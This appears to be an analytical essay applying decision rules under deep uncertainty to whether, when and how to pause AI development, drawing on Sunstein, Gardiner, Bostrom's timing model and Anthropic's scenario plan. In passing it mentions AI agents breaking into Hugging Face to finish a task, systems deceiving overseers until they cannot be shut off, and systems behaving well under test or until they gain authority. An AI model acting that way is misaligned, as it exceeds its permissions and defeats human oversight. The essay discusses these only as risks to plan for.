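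John Rawls used maximin to argue for principles of justice, but described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Jon Elster recommended it for decisions about nuclear power when the options' best outcomes are equally good. Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is the right way to interpret precaution.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates why few people want to use maximin for every decision. One option yields 7 or 6 points, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better, giving up the chance of 8 more points to avoid losing 1. Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose this way. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when no probabilities can be assigned, since calling a choice too cautious assumes that the bad outcome is unlikely. The objection holds if people know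 that the bad outcome is very unlikely.

Minimax regret gives some weight to missed benefits. An option's regret in each case is the gap between its score and the best score available in that case. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret, easy | Regret, middle | Regret, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
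| Proceed now | 0 | 1,070 | 1,000 | 1,070 |
| Go ahead in stages | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret favours proceeding in stages because halting would give up 100 points in the easy case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued in 1993 that counting such losses makes minimax regret a better form of precaution than maximin. Hansson disagrees, and gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would do some harm to the animals that drink from it. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, while Hansson thinks it is more cautious to do nothing. Maximin also favours doing nothing, because adding the chemical could result in both a dead lake and sick animals.

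Robust satisficing means deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it across the widest range of possible futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as an alternative to maximising expected value. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty, also favour it.

In the example, everything depends on the standard:

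- If a good enough score is 90, only proceeding ever reaches it, and only in the easy case.
- If it is 50, stages reach it in two cases, proceeding in one and halting in none.
- If it is 0, halting reaches it in all three.

Lempert and his colleagues often ask for small regret instead of a high score, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret must be. They also suspect that counting the futures in which an option is good enough implicitly relies on probabilities. Suppose good enough means a regret of no more than 50. Stages then pass in the easy and middle cases, and halting passes only in the hard case. But if an analyst divides the hard case into three versions, halting passes in three futures and stages still pass in two. Halting now wins because the count gives each listed future equal weight, much as if each were equally likely.

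A decision-maker can instead count how many of the probability estimates that the evidence allows give an option a good enough expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this approach by comparing it to voting. Suppose the staged plan is best under 60% of the estimates and halting is best under 40%. If the plan has two similar versions, each might be best under only 30%, so halting would win if only the best option under each estimate counted. Counting every option that is good enough under each estimate avoids splitting the vote.

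The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a credible threat of grave harm justifies protection before anyone has proved the harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, agreed at a United Nations conference, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one argument for proceeding but doesn't determine which option to choose. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further, saying that people should take precautions and that whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

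Martin Peterson has described a more exact version, in which the decision-maker first removes any option that could lead to an outcome below a fixed floor. A floor of −500 removes proceeding, and the decision-maker could then choose between the other two options by expected value. Similarly, when Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people how to distribute goods, most wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum.

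### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of strong forms of precaution. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a rule against every step that creates a risk gives no direction. Regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so the rule forbids them all.

Halting looks safe in the table because it scores zero in every case, which assumes that nobody loses anything by going without more capable AI. If halting instead scores −70 in every case, because people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, a rule against any possible harm forbids all three options. Maximin still gives an answer, but the answer is now stages instead of halting, since a worst case of −60 is better than −70.

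Going ahead in stages now beats halting in all three cases, so there is no reason to halt under any of these rules. If halting led to a loss of 50 instead, maximin would favour it again. People who defend a halt on the basis of its worst case therefore have to argue that halting would do less harm than the worst result of going ahead in stages, not just describe how badly AI could go.

Sunstein attributes the appeal of precaution partly to psychology. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and many believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human action. They also pay more attention to dangers they can easily recall. People would see a death caused by an AI as a loss but accept a death from a disease that AI might have cured as a normal part of life.

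Defenders of the principle say that few people have proposed the rule Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall argues that the objection works only if any risk triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm. Under Daniel Steel's consistency test, a version must not recommend against its own precautions. In the example, a rule triggered by losses above 500 passes this test because it forbids proceeding but allows stages and halting, even when halting loses 70.

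Steel also looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had not regulated at all, and where they had, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Halting AI development worldwide would be a much larger intervention, so this record supports modest precautions better than it supports a halt.

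The reply is strong as long as only one option risks catastrophe. It is weaker if halting could also lead to one, for instance because careful developers stop and careless ones continue. A principle triggered by catastrophic risk would then apply to both options, and people would have to compare how credible the two threats are.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports measures against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians may delay without good cause when the costs of protection come now and the benefits much later. In 2024 he included AI among the problems for which strong protective measures are reasonable if the probabilities are unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn.

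### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when maximin makes sense. In one of his examples, option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems the obvious choice. Gardiner's precautionary principle, adapted from Rawls, recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

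- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

One condition for using maximin is that no reliable probabilities are available. AI risk fits this condition fairly well, because experts' estimates differ enormously and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against. But Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation, and that people can usually give at least a range. If everyone's range for the hard case was between 5% and 40%, maximin would be unnecessary in the example. People who distrust even those limits have more reason to use it.

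Someone with exact probabilities might still want to give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for doing so. A person may assume unfavourable probabilities because the real ones are unclear, or may care more about worse outcomes even when the probabilities are clear. Only the first reason depends on Gardiner's condition about probabilities.

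**Little to gain.** Of the conditions, AI fits this one worst. Gardiner argued that climate policy meets it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions, but Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Defenders can reply that a temporary halt would only postpone most of those gains, though people who die in the meantime would lose them. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. Human extinction is a plausible example. On that reading, the condition would still hold even if the gains from AI were very large.

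**Unacceptable alternatives.** Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, which counts against proceeding. But maximin also rejects the staged option, whose worst outcome in the table is −60, a real but recoverable loss. Gardiner's conditions therefore support giving up the extra 20 points that proceeding offers in the easy case to avoid a possible loss of 1,000, but not giving up 80 or 70 points to avoid a loss of 60.

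This assumes that developers can stop in the hard case. If a system deceives its overseers until they can no longer switch it off, proceeding in stages also scores −1,000 in that case. Maximin, minimax regret and expected value with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then all favour halting. At those probabilities, proceeding in stages has a positive expected value only if stopping would succeed in at least about a third of hard cases. Bensinger and colleagues expect it to fail, while people who think each generation of AI can oversee the next expect it to work. In this example, that disagreement affects the decision more than the choice between minimax regret and expected value.

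**Realistic threats.** This condition is meant to exclude far-fetched disasters, but Sunstein notices that calling an outcome unrealistic requires some idea of its probability, which is unavailable under the condition about probabilities. David Resnik proposes judging plausibility on scientific grounds instead, such as whether a threat is coherent and has precedents. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are a precedent for systems knowingly crossing a limit to finish a task, but not for systems that can take control away from humanity, which many critics find far-fetched.

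*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar problem about whether AIs can suffer. Some researchers want precautions to apply once the probability of sentience passes a threshold, but people who are deeply uncertain may be unable to say whether a system has passed it. A threshold for catastrophic risk would have the same weakness, and would work best for systems far from the threshold, such as spam filters.

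*There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single rule or formula captures precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. The same could be true of AI. Testing a model before release and keeping a working off switch are both precautions, but neither is a stronger form of the other.

### Searching for the ways a plan can fail

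So far, each option has been a row of fixed numbers. In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts look for the conditions under which a plan would go wrong, then try to improve the plan. Mogensen and Thorstad explain it using a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two.

Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of an economy in which many different people and firms decide how to use energy. Where the evidence did not settle a number, they used a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the effect of energy costs on economic growth. These ranges produced too many combinations to test, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert identified the five factors that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and recorded each policy's regret in every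 future.

The result was a description of when each policy works. The combination could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and if the new technologies either became cheaper with scale or gave their users a chance to learn something. In the last step of such an analysis, analysts search the full range of futures again for those in which the favoured policy does badly. They can then change the policy and repeat the process.

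For AI, the plan might be to release each new model only after it passes an audit, and to stop if one fails. Analysts would vary their assumptions about how often audits miss a dangerous model, how much more capable each model is than the last, and how far behind the competitors are. Suppose they found that the plan usually fails when audits miss more than one dangerous model in five and a competitor is less than six months behind. Even without knowing how likely those conditions are, a government would then know that the plan needs either better audits or an agreement with competitors.

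No published study appears to have applied this full process to deciding whether to build AI systems whose values nobody can check, though researchers have proposed or tried parts of it.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating an AI's policy, meaning its way of making decisions, across many possible futures. The AI may use the policy only if the share of simulated runs that break a rule and the average loss in the worst runs both stay below limits set by the institution in charge. The institution compares expected value only among the policies that pass, as in Peterson's version of precaution. Duffey acknowledges that choosing the limits is a value judgement, because stricter limits prevent more of the rare disasters but also block more harmless actions.

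*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulation of a staged approach, in which an organization gave an AI less authority when its behaviour got worse and more when the evidence about it improved. The simulation covered AIs that were degraded, noisy, improving or reliable, but not the case that worries Hubinger, in which an AI behaves reliably until it has enough authority to do something else.

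People can also look for failures without a computer model. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, and claims that many proposals fail at that step. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises at RAND in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They tested how institutions would handle a crisis caused by AI misuse, not whether developers could give an AI the right values.

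Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply robustness to national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open. They do not aim to win the AI race or to slow it down, so their strategy could be combined with any of the three options in the table.

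The main obstacle to a full computer search is building the model. Economists disagree about how energy prices affect growth, but they can agree on a range. Nobody knows how to simulate training that gives a system hidden goals with comparable confidence, and a search can find only the failures that its model can produce. Exercises with people can reveal problems that no programmer thought of, but ten exercises cover far fewer possibilities than 1,611 simulated futures. It would make sense to use both, adding the failures that people discover to the next version of the model.

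### Whether states already owe precaution

Governments may not be entirely free to choose a rule. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

Some writers argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life together create a duty to regulate AI before anyone has proved the danger. They accept that there is no scientific agreement on how likely serious harm from AI is, and say that most experts who give warnings do not claim the probability is high. But they hold that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so uncertainty cannot excuse inaction when the possible harm is so great. The right to life in human rights law, they add, requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

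Druzin and colleagues found that existing rules did not meet this duty. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, for example, did not directly address the risk of extinction.

The argument depends heavily on the legal status of the precautionary principle. Sunstein's 2003 article quotes legal scholars who found opinion divided on whether the principle had become binding custom, and an American official who compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Even if a court accepted the duty, a state might satisfy it by requiring developers to proceed in stages. The argument is therefore stronger against a government that does nothing than for any particular measure.

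### How to tell when someone is misusing a rule

Expected value is the only one of these rules that makes full use of information about probabilities, so ignoring it is hard to justify when that information is good. Hansson calls its typical misuse the "tuxedo fallacy", which is treating the real world like a casino where everyone knows the odds. One way to detect this mistake is to check how far the probabilities could move before the recommendation changed. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the case for stages holds even if they change a lot. But the case for proceeding at 0.99 fails if the chance of trouble rises from 1% to a little over 2%, and nobody can estimate the difficulty of alignment that precisely.

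Maximin suits a choice in which one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it requires giving up little. People misuse it when they describe the worst case of one option in detail and count the worst cases of the others as zero. They may also misuse it by applying it to one danger at a time. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with serious hazards that are up to 90% likely. If it spends everything on eliminating the first possible catastrophe, it will have nothing left for hazards that are very likely to happen.

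Minimax regret is useful for people who will be held responsible for missed benefits as well as for harm. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. For example, a plan to destroy the world's AI chips might score 50 in the hard case and −500 in the other two. Its largest regret is 600, so the rule doesn't select it. But including it raises the largest regret for stages from 60 to 110, while halting's stays at 100, so the rule now selects halting. A reader should therefore check whether the recommendation stays the same when the least plausible options are removed.

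Robust satisficing helps when people with different forecasts need a plan that all of them can accept. It is also easy to manipulate. In the example, a standard of 90 can justify proceeding, 50 can justify stages, and 0 can justify halting. A company should publish its standard and its list of futures before it runs the analysis. If it later changes either one, it should explain why and show which plan it would have chosen under the original.

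The precautionary principle is a useful answer to people who treat a lack of proof of harm as evidence of safety, as governments did for years with asbestos. Gordon Worley is similarly cautious in choosing alignment research, preferring to reject a method that would have worked over accepting one that will fail. But people can also use precaution for their own advantage, as in Sunstein's example of European farmers who invoked it against American competitors growing genetically modified crops. An established AI company could likewise call for strict limits on new developers while continuing its own work, and it would be fair to ask whether the company accepts the same limits.

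## Deciding whether to wait, and for how long

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might have saved some of them by transforming medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first.

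### When launching lengthens lives

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

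(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much people would gain from a successful launch. If they could expect to live 60 years after it instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. But in the discussion under the web edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One reader asks what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got it. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk of extinction would be worth taking for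 that.

Even a launch that passes this test may be badly timed. The test compares launching now with never launching, and launching in ten years might be better than either.

### How long to wait

To find the best time, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. An average of 40 years left means a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the expected years of life from launching at time *t* are

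*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. *E*(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already at or below *p**, waiting only loses lives. The second column below comes from this formula, and the waiting times are Bostrom's.

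| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

An early launch is best when safety research progresses either very slowly or very fast. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, a year's delay is expected to lose more lives than it saves. At 99% a year, almost all of the danger is gone within months, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits are best when progress falls between these extremes or the starting risk is extremely high. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years. If it stays at 99%, it is best never to launch.

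Bostrom then refines the case with a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly cut, where the best wait is 9.4 years. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before raises the wait to 11.3 years, because distant centuries then count for less and dying soon counts for relatively more. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It goes back up to 8.4 years if extra years matter less to people who already have many, which Bostrom assumes because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

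He concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result, which seems right for moderate progress. With slow progress, the answer is much less stable. If the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year, the best choice in the simple model is to launch at once, even though everyone has a 50% chance of dying. Adding the 3% discount alone makes it best to wait 29 years, and then making later life twice as good makes it best to launch at once again. Nobody knows the true rate of progress, so a decision-maker who uses the model when progress may be this slow is mostly relying on a guess about how good life will be.

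### The same test with a different loss

Some invented numbers show where the urgency comes from. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and another year's work would reduce that by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But about 2.5% of people would die during the year. A person alive today therefore has an 80% chance of reaching a successful future if the launch is immediate, and a chance of

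0.975 × 0.82 ≈ 80%

if it happens a year later. The year only just pays for itself. The next one doesn't, because a tenth of 18% is a smaller improvement.

Now suppose the decision-maker wants humanity to have a long, good future and doesn't mind which people live in it. Deaths from old age during the wait no longer count against waiting, since new people are born. The remaining risk of waiting is that another existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, comes first. Assume the chance of that is 0.1% a year.

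If the current risk from launching is *p* and another year's work removes a tenth of it, the chance of success rises by a relative 0.1*p*/(1 − *p*). At a risk of 20%, this gain is 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% lost by waiting a year. Waiting remains worthwhile until the gain falls to about 0.1%, when the risk is just under 1%. That takes about 29 years. Waiting that long would raise humanity's overall chance of a good future from 80% to 96%, but about half of the people alive today would die before the launch.

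So the same beliefs about AI support waiting less than a year or nearly three decades, depending on whose losses count. The answer also depends on the other risks to humanity's survival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if not. In the invented case, if other catastrophes had a 2.5% chance of ending humanity each year, even someone who cared only about the long future would wait less than a year.

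Most people probably care about both the living and those who come later. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, and those people would still expect to live another 1,008 years. If they were willing to give up half, the optimal wait was at least 28 years in every case Bostrom had listed. The case for hurrying therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight, and a person could reject it while being far from fully committed to putting the long term first.

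### Objections, and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still promoting it. He calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half.

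The first sentence of the paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without stating any condition. The second sentence does mention the "person-affecting stance", but Oliver Habryka complains about the unconditional opening in the web discussion because he thinks almost no reader will realise how much the conclusion depends on that moral assumption.

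Habryka also objects to the assumption itself. He argues that if any earlier generation had acted on it, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He adds that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile, even if they all lived happy lives. That outcome would not count as a loss in a calculation that includes only the welfare of the living.

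Jan Kulveit similarly argues that quality-adjusted life years leave out things living people care about, such as their children's happiness, the world's survival and, for some, living in a world they understand. Häggström also thinks the calculation ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

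Bostrom answers that he does not endorse the stance as the whole of morality, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. If ethics is complicated, he argues, it makes sense to work out the parts separately, as his earlier papers did with the interests of future people. He adds that governments are closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, and that they often leave later generations with large debts. He thinks the effects of family feeling roughly cancel out, because grandparents might wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might hurry for their grandparents' sake.

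That last reply works for living relatives, but not for the wish that there be people after us, because no opposite wish cancels it. A defender of Bostrom in the same discussion doubts that this wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But people who have fewer children can still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any. Bostrom's point about governments shows only that they give the future limited weight, and in the rerun of his model, limited weight can be enough to justify a decade's delay.

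Another reader points out that the model treats a 32% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a random 32% of the population. Most people would call the second a massacre, but it is less bad for anyone who cares what happens afterwards, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He also says he meant the 97% figure to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable.

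Several readers think Bostrom has left out other ways to save the living, such as research on ageing or cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agrees that progress on either would make a longer wait reasonable. In the paper, he imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, since most people could expect to still be alive. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main waiting times don't account for it. They also don't account for futures worse than death, such as a world in which a few people control the AI and everyone else is at their mercy.

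Häggström's remaining objection is about who decides. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits is a bit much, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. When Kulveit said that the patient in the surgery story gets no say, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the trade-offs first. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a laboratory to act on the result. The question of consent is also hard to avoid because, according to the calculation, no single date is best for everyone. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and young, healthy people have more to lose.

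### What would end a pause

People who want AI development to slow down or stop disagree mainly about what conditions would allow it to resume. Irving, who doubts that the basic debates about AI risk will be settled in time, wants a slowdown now.

Großmann quotes MIRI's demand for a complete stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date. But according to Bostrom, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically enhanced geniuses would help prepare for it.

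The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The requirement for public buy-in is close to what Häggström asks for. It also means that a technical solution would not end the ban if the public still did not want superintelligence.

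Großmann warns that a solution to alignment may never come, and that waiting for one could delay measures that people already need. This is a strong objection to a condition that requires alignment to be solved, particularly if people have to keep maintaining alignment as the world changes. It is a weaker objection to pausing itself. A government can stop the largest training runs and, in the same year, make its institutions more resilient to existing AI, as Großmann wants. Scientific consensus is also an easier condition to meet than a general proof, since scientists agree that many things are safe enough without having proved it.

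If the hard case is true and no research will ever reduce the risk, a temporary pause only postpones that risk, and the choice is between accepting it and giving up superintelligence permanently. A pause is most valuable in the middle case. Because nobody knows which case is true, it would help to decide in advance how much progress to expect by a certain date, and what to do if that progress doesn't happen.

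Bostrom's model would not postpone the launch forever, because the risk keeps falling and the remaining wait shrinks with it. One reader had worried that each year's survivors would run the model again and get the same answer. But Bostrom describes two ways in which real people might never stop postponing. They might act like a swimmer at the edge of cold water, who is always willing to go in a little later. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and fairly young, with decades left to live, and hand over to successors in the same position.

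### Stopping late

Bostrom expects a pause to do the most good after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the superintelligent system, they can probe it and use its abilities to speed up the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

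In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 10% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% at the start of the five years, the best pause before release is 3.6 months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. When the decision-maker can also speed up the first phase, the best policy is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 20%, that means building the system immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

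The lengths of these pauses largely reflect Bostrom's assumptions about when fast progress ends, because in his model the best choice is usually to wait until then. He assumed that the fastest phase lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months) and that the two fast phases together last 1.3 years.

In the model, Bostrom also assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system in the laboratory carries no such risk, though he does consider a separate rise in death rates while the system waits for release. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. If a superintelligence could do damage from inside the laboratory, rushing to build it to study it would also bring the danger forward.

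In another model, developers don't know the risk and learn about it from tests. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. A test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so a system with a 99% chance of causing catastrophe passes only 1% of the time. If we ignore any safety work between tests, a single pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, instead of fixing a date in advance. That seems sensible, but real tests may be less informative than the model assumes, because a real system might recognise a test and behave well.

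A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that people may then conclude that it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help more. But if Irving is right about the unresolved debates, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is time to slow down. One reader objects that Bostrom's plan could leave the pause too late, like driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

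### Rivals who do not stop

A developer who waits may be overtaken by one who is less careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer could launch today with a 20% risk or wait a year and reduce it to 18%. A rival is working on a system with a 40% risk. If *q* is the chance that the rival launches during that year, the chance of a good outcome after waiting is

0.82 × (1 − *q*) + 0.60 × *q*.

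This is higher than 80% only if *q* is below about 9%, so even a small chance of losing the race can cancel out the benefit of a year's safety work.

The result changes if the rival's system is no more dangerous than the developer's own. With a 20% risk on both sides, waiting never lowers the chance of a good outcome, whoever launches first. A company that says it can't slow down because of its rivals is therefore claiming to be safer than they are, and its rivals may well believe the same about themselves. Each could then launch early even though all would prefer that everyone wait.

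Governments have another reason to take more risk than humanity as a whole should. Suppose a government fears a 1% chance each year that its country will be destroyed in a war, and expects superintelligence to protect the country. In the earlier example of the long future, replacing the 0.1% yearly loss with 1% shortens the best wait from 29 years to about 8 and raises the risk at launch from just under 1% to almost 9%.

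Bostrom compares several kinds of pause. The leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, and the pauses OpenAI made on its own in 2026 each lasted two weeks or less. A national moratorium can last longer, though work may move abroad, or into the military if the law exempts national security. An international ban also covers rivals abroad, provided inspectors can detect cheating. Its drawback, for Bostrom, is that it could become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

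A pause can also fail without any rival breaking it. If an agreement stops only the training of large models, chips and algorithms keep improving, and developers can make a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have no chance to get used to the systems in between. A reader replies that this describes a failed pause, and that a successful one would restrict chips and algorithms as well. Those restrictions would prevent the jump but require far more surveillance, and Bostrom's list of dangers includes a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism.

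If the safety windfall is real, competition is much less of an obstacle to a short, late pause than to a long one. At Bostrom's assumed rate, 3.6 months of work on the finished system would reduce a 20% risk to about 14%. In the invented race, that pause would be worthwhile as long as the rival had less than a 23% chance of launching first. A leader with a few months to spare might manage it alone, but not the 1.3-year pause that is best in the same model when the risk is higher. For that, even someone who shares Bostrom's values would need an agreement between the leading developers or their governments. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China, if they were level, could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. They would have to work out those inspections beforehand, because negotiating them could take longer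 than the pause.

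## Choosing which alignment research to rely on

A pause helps only if researchers spend it on work that makes the next system safer, and nobody knows which work that is. Funders have to decide how much effort each method deserves, and developers have to decide how far to trust a method. These decisions need different standards because funding a method that fails loses money, while depending on one that fails could cause permanent harm.

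### Anthropic's plan for three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios, which correspond closely to the easy, middle and hard cases.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, and perhaps help policymakers with problems such as shifts in power |
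| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control or give values to a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods cannot prevent catastrophe, and raise the alarm so that institutions stop dangerous development |

If the situation were only "near-pessimistic", Anthropic thought the right response might be to put everyone's effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

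The company chose a portfolio of research instead of planning for only one scenario. It focused mostly on the intermediate scenario, where research seemed most likely to change the outcome. Some of the work looks for better ways to make AI systems safe, and some looks for better ways to tell how safe they are. In a pessimistic scenario, repeated failure to make systems safe would be the main evidence that the problem has no solution, and good measurements would help convince others of this.

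Anthropic also warned that pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore said it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

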